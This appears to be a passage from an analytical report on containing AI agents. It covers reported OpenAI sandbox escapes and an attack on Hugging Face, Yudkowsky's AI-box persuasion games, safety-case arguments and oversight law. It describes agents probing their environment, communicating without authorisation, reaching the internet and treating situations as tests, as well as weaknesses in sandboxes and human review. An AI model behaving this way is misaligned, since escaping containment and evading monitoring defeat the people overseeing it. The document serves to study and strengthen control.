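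In a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the attack, agents increasingly searched for hidden files, inspected network settings and tested the limits of their tools, and training then reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began when agents that had learned to work in teams did the same on tasks they were meant to do alone. A stronger sandbox might have prevented the attack, but the model would have kept these tendencies when used for other work outside it.

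The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, arguing that better infrastructure and safeguards will not be enough if models keep improving, so developers need to fix the training that produces this behaviour. Mowshowitz admits, "We do not know how to do that." This is also a good argument for containment, because companies have to limit the damage until they can fix the training.

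OpenAI is not the only source of evidence for the misaligned behaviour. METR's outside investigators read many of the agents' messages and reached similar conclusions about what the agents were trying to do. This outside evidence matters because some people doubt the developers' motives. An expert interviewed for Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) says cynics in the security community suspect that companies publicise sandbox escapes to prepare for a claim that they have built artificial general intelligence. A company might also prefer a story about a remarkable model to one about a badly designed network.

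### The view that ordinary practice would have been enough

Thomas Ptacek, a security specialist whom Willison quotes, was unimpressed by the escape itself. He believes a freely available model from 2025, with suitable software around it, could have done much the same in most networks. On this view, the incident surprised only people who had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were secure.

A practitioner named Keirstead told The Stack, a technology news site, that OpenAI should have made outward connections impossible. Keirstead said data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction, are standard in high-security tests. An agent that needed a package would ask an operator or another agent, who would put it somewhere the first agent could read but not write. This arrangement would have closed the route that OpenAI's agents used for both the message board and the internet. Keirstead also thought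 that nobody had been monitoring the environment, but a monitoring tool had raised an alert in June.

Alderson, who writes about software, thinks the deeper problem is that AI developers are used to safeguards that work most of the time. Security engineers count a known flaw as fixed only when the fix works every time. Alderson points to a sandbox in which OpenAI's allowlist covered a cloud provider's entire storage service and did not check that an address belonged to that service. A competent security review would have rejected that design.

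Alderson's criticism of the June alert is harder to address with better engineering, because staff understood the alert and still let the test continue. Hiring more security experts would not have helped if nobody listened when they wanted to stop the test.

OpenAI had chosen to give isolated agents a service with its own internet connection. Without that connection, the previously unknown flaws the agents exploited would have been much less useful, so the usual reply that no checklist could have included those flaws is only partly convincing. However, OpenAI tightened its isolation after July and an agent still got online in September, so applying ordinary practice was evidently harder than it sounds.

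Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) agree in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that OpenAI took inadequate precautions and that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But they reject the idea that controlling agents only requires applying 30-year-old security methods. They want more research into control, tools that make existing methods easier to use, and changes inside companies so that people use them.

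Kapoor and Narayanan expect further work on control to achieve more than further work on alignment. They admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They are somewhat reassured that the agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were still bad at hiding their traces. That reassurance may not last, because newer models often treat their situation as a possible test.

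All these arguments support removing any connection that the payments company's bug-fixing agent does not need, but they differ on how safe the company would then be. A carefully built sandbox should hold if Ptacek and Keirstead are right, while the arguments from OpenAI and Zvi imply that safety also depends on what sort of model the company puts inside it.

### Persuading the gatekeeper

In 2002 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began testing an extreme form of this problem in role-playing experiments with people who believed they could keep a superintelligent AI confined. Yudkowsky played the AI, and the other person played a gatekeeper who had to talk to it, only by text, for at least two hours. The first two gatekeepers agreed to let the AI out. In three later games for larger sums of money, Yudkowsky persuaded the gatekeeper once and failed twice.

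Yudkowsky did not release the conversations, so outsiders cannot judge what persuaded the gatekeepers or whether it would work on anyone else. Five games with volunteers are weak evidence about human reviewers in general, but they suggest that someone who is sure they will refuse can still be persuaded.

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined an "oracle AI", which acts on the world only by answering questions. They found weaknesses both in ways to confine such a system and in ways to shape its goals. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous, partly because its answers could manipulate the people who read them.

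A pull request, like an oracle's answer, should change nothing until somebody accepts it. The payments engineer is in some ways worse placed than Yudkowsky's gatekeepers, who knew that the other player wanted to get out, because the engineer asked for the fix and expects it to help. But the engineer can test the code, while the gatekeepers had only a conversation to go on. The gatekeeper comparison also doesn't cover the incidents of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents got online without persuading anybody.

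### Four kinds of safety argument

A safety case makes a company write down which of these claims it is relying on. In a 2024 paper called *Safety Cases*, Joshua Clymer and three co-authors sorted the arguments a developer could make into four kinds:

- Inability: the AI could not cause a catastrophe even if nobody restrained it.
- Control: the AI might be able to cause one without restraints, but the measures around it would prevent it.
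- Trustworthiness: the AI could cause one despite those measures, but it would not, because it behaves as its developers intend.
- Deference: AI advisers that people have good reason to trust judge the system to be safe.

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely more on the later kinds of argument as models became more capable. The simplest argument is inability, meaning that the model can't cause the harm in question, but developers can no longer claim this about hacking. The payments company is making a control argument when it relies on isolation and human approval, although the losses it fears are much smaller than the catastrophes the paper considers.

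A control argument has to work even if the model tries to defeat it, so a good record of handling honest mistakes is not enough evidence. The company would need someone to play a hostile proposer, attack the sandbox and submit changes designed to get past the engineers. Few of the experiments on reviewers test anything close to this. If the company relies on the agent's good behaviour to make up for weak review, it is making a trustworthiness argument, perhaps without realising it.

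OpenAI began to set out its own approach in September 2026 with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model earns rewards for what it does. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

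By November, OpenAI required a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and another before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* assigns different protections to each stage. Sandboxes contain models during research. OpenAI tests alignment and monitors behaviour closely before and during staff use, and adds protections against misuse and misalignment at scale after release.

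In Clymer and colleagues' terms, the research stage relies mainly on control, and later stages add evidence of trustworthiness. This order makes sense because a model in development may not have finished its safety training. But that evidence comes largely from alignment tests, which are hard to interpret when a model suspects in nearly every run that it is being tested.

A control argument can rest on a false assumption, as OpenAI found in September when a model reached the internet despite a safety case that relied on its being offline. Because the assumption was written down, it was clear what had failed. A company can also test a written assumption before it starts a run.

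### What official texts require

Security experts quoted in Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* want tighter oversight of AI companies instead of panic. The expert in the Harvard Gazette interview thinks good regulation is still possible but tricky, because containing models is a "socio-technical problem" that sandboxes alone cannot solve. Existing laws and guidance call for human oversight, but they differ on whether anyone has to show that it works.

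Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, reject or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. That awareness may not help much, since training flight crews about automation bias reduced only one of the two kinds of error they made.

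When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The requirement to verify separately matters, since hospital nurses seldom carry out their double-checks independently.

The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An agent that repairs a payments program probably does not count as high-risk, so Article 14 may never apply to the payments company's bug fix.

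Article 14 requires human oversight to be effective, so an approval button alone is not enough. Article 9 also requires providers to test that high-risk systems comply with the Act's requirements, including those on oversight. But neither article sets a minimum catch rate or requires providers to measure how many planted faults their reviewers find. A provider could try to show compliance through design documents and instructions.

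The six cyber security agencies' guidance on agents is advisory. Its main rules on approval cover which actions need a person's consent and who decides this, so an organisation could follow them fully without knowing how many harmful requests its reviewers catch. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary 2023 AI Risk Management Framework goes a little further. It asks organisations to assess their human oversight processes as well as define and document them, but lets them choose the method of assessment.

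The newest US commitments could require stronger evidence, but their details are not settled. Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines implement voluntary commitments the companies signed in September.

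Much will depend on what the standards tell auditors to examine. CoSAI wants companies to verify before every run that a sandbox blocks what it should, and an auditor can ask to see the results. The equivalent test for human approval would be to plant known defects among real changes and count how many the reviewers find. Checking only that approvals exist would be much easier but far less informative. At Bashi, the London startup, such a check would have passed even changes that only agents had approved.
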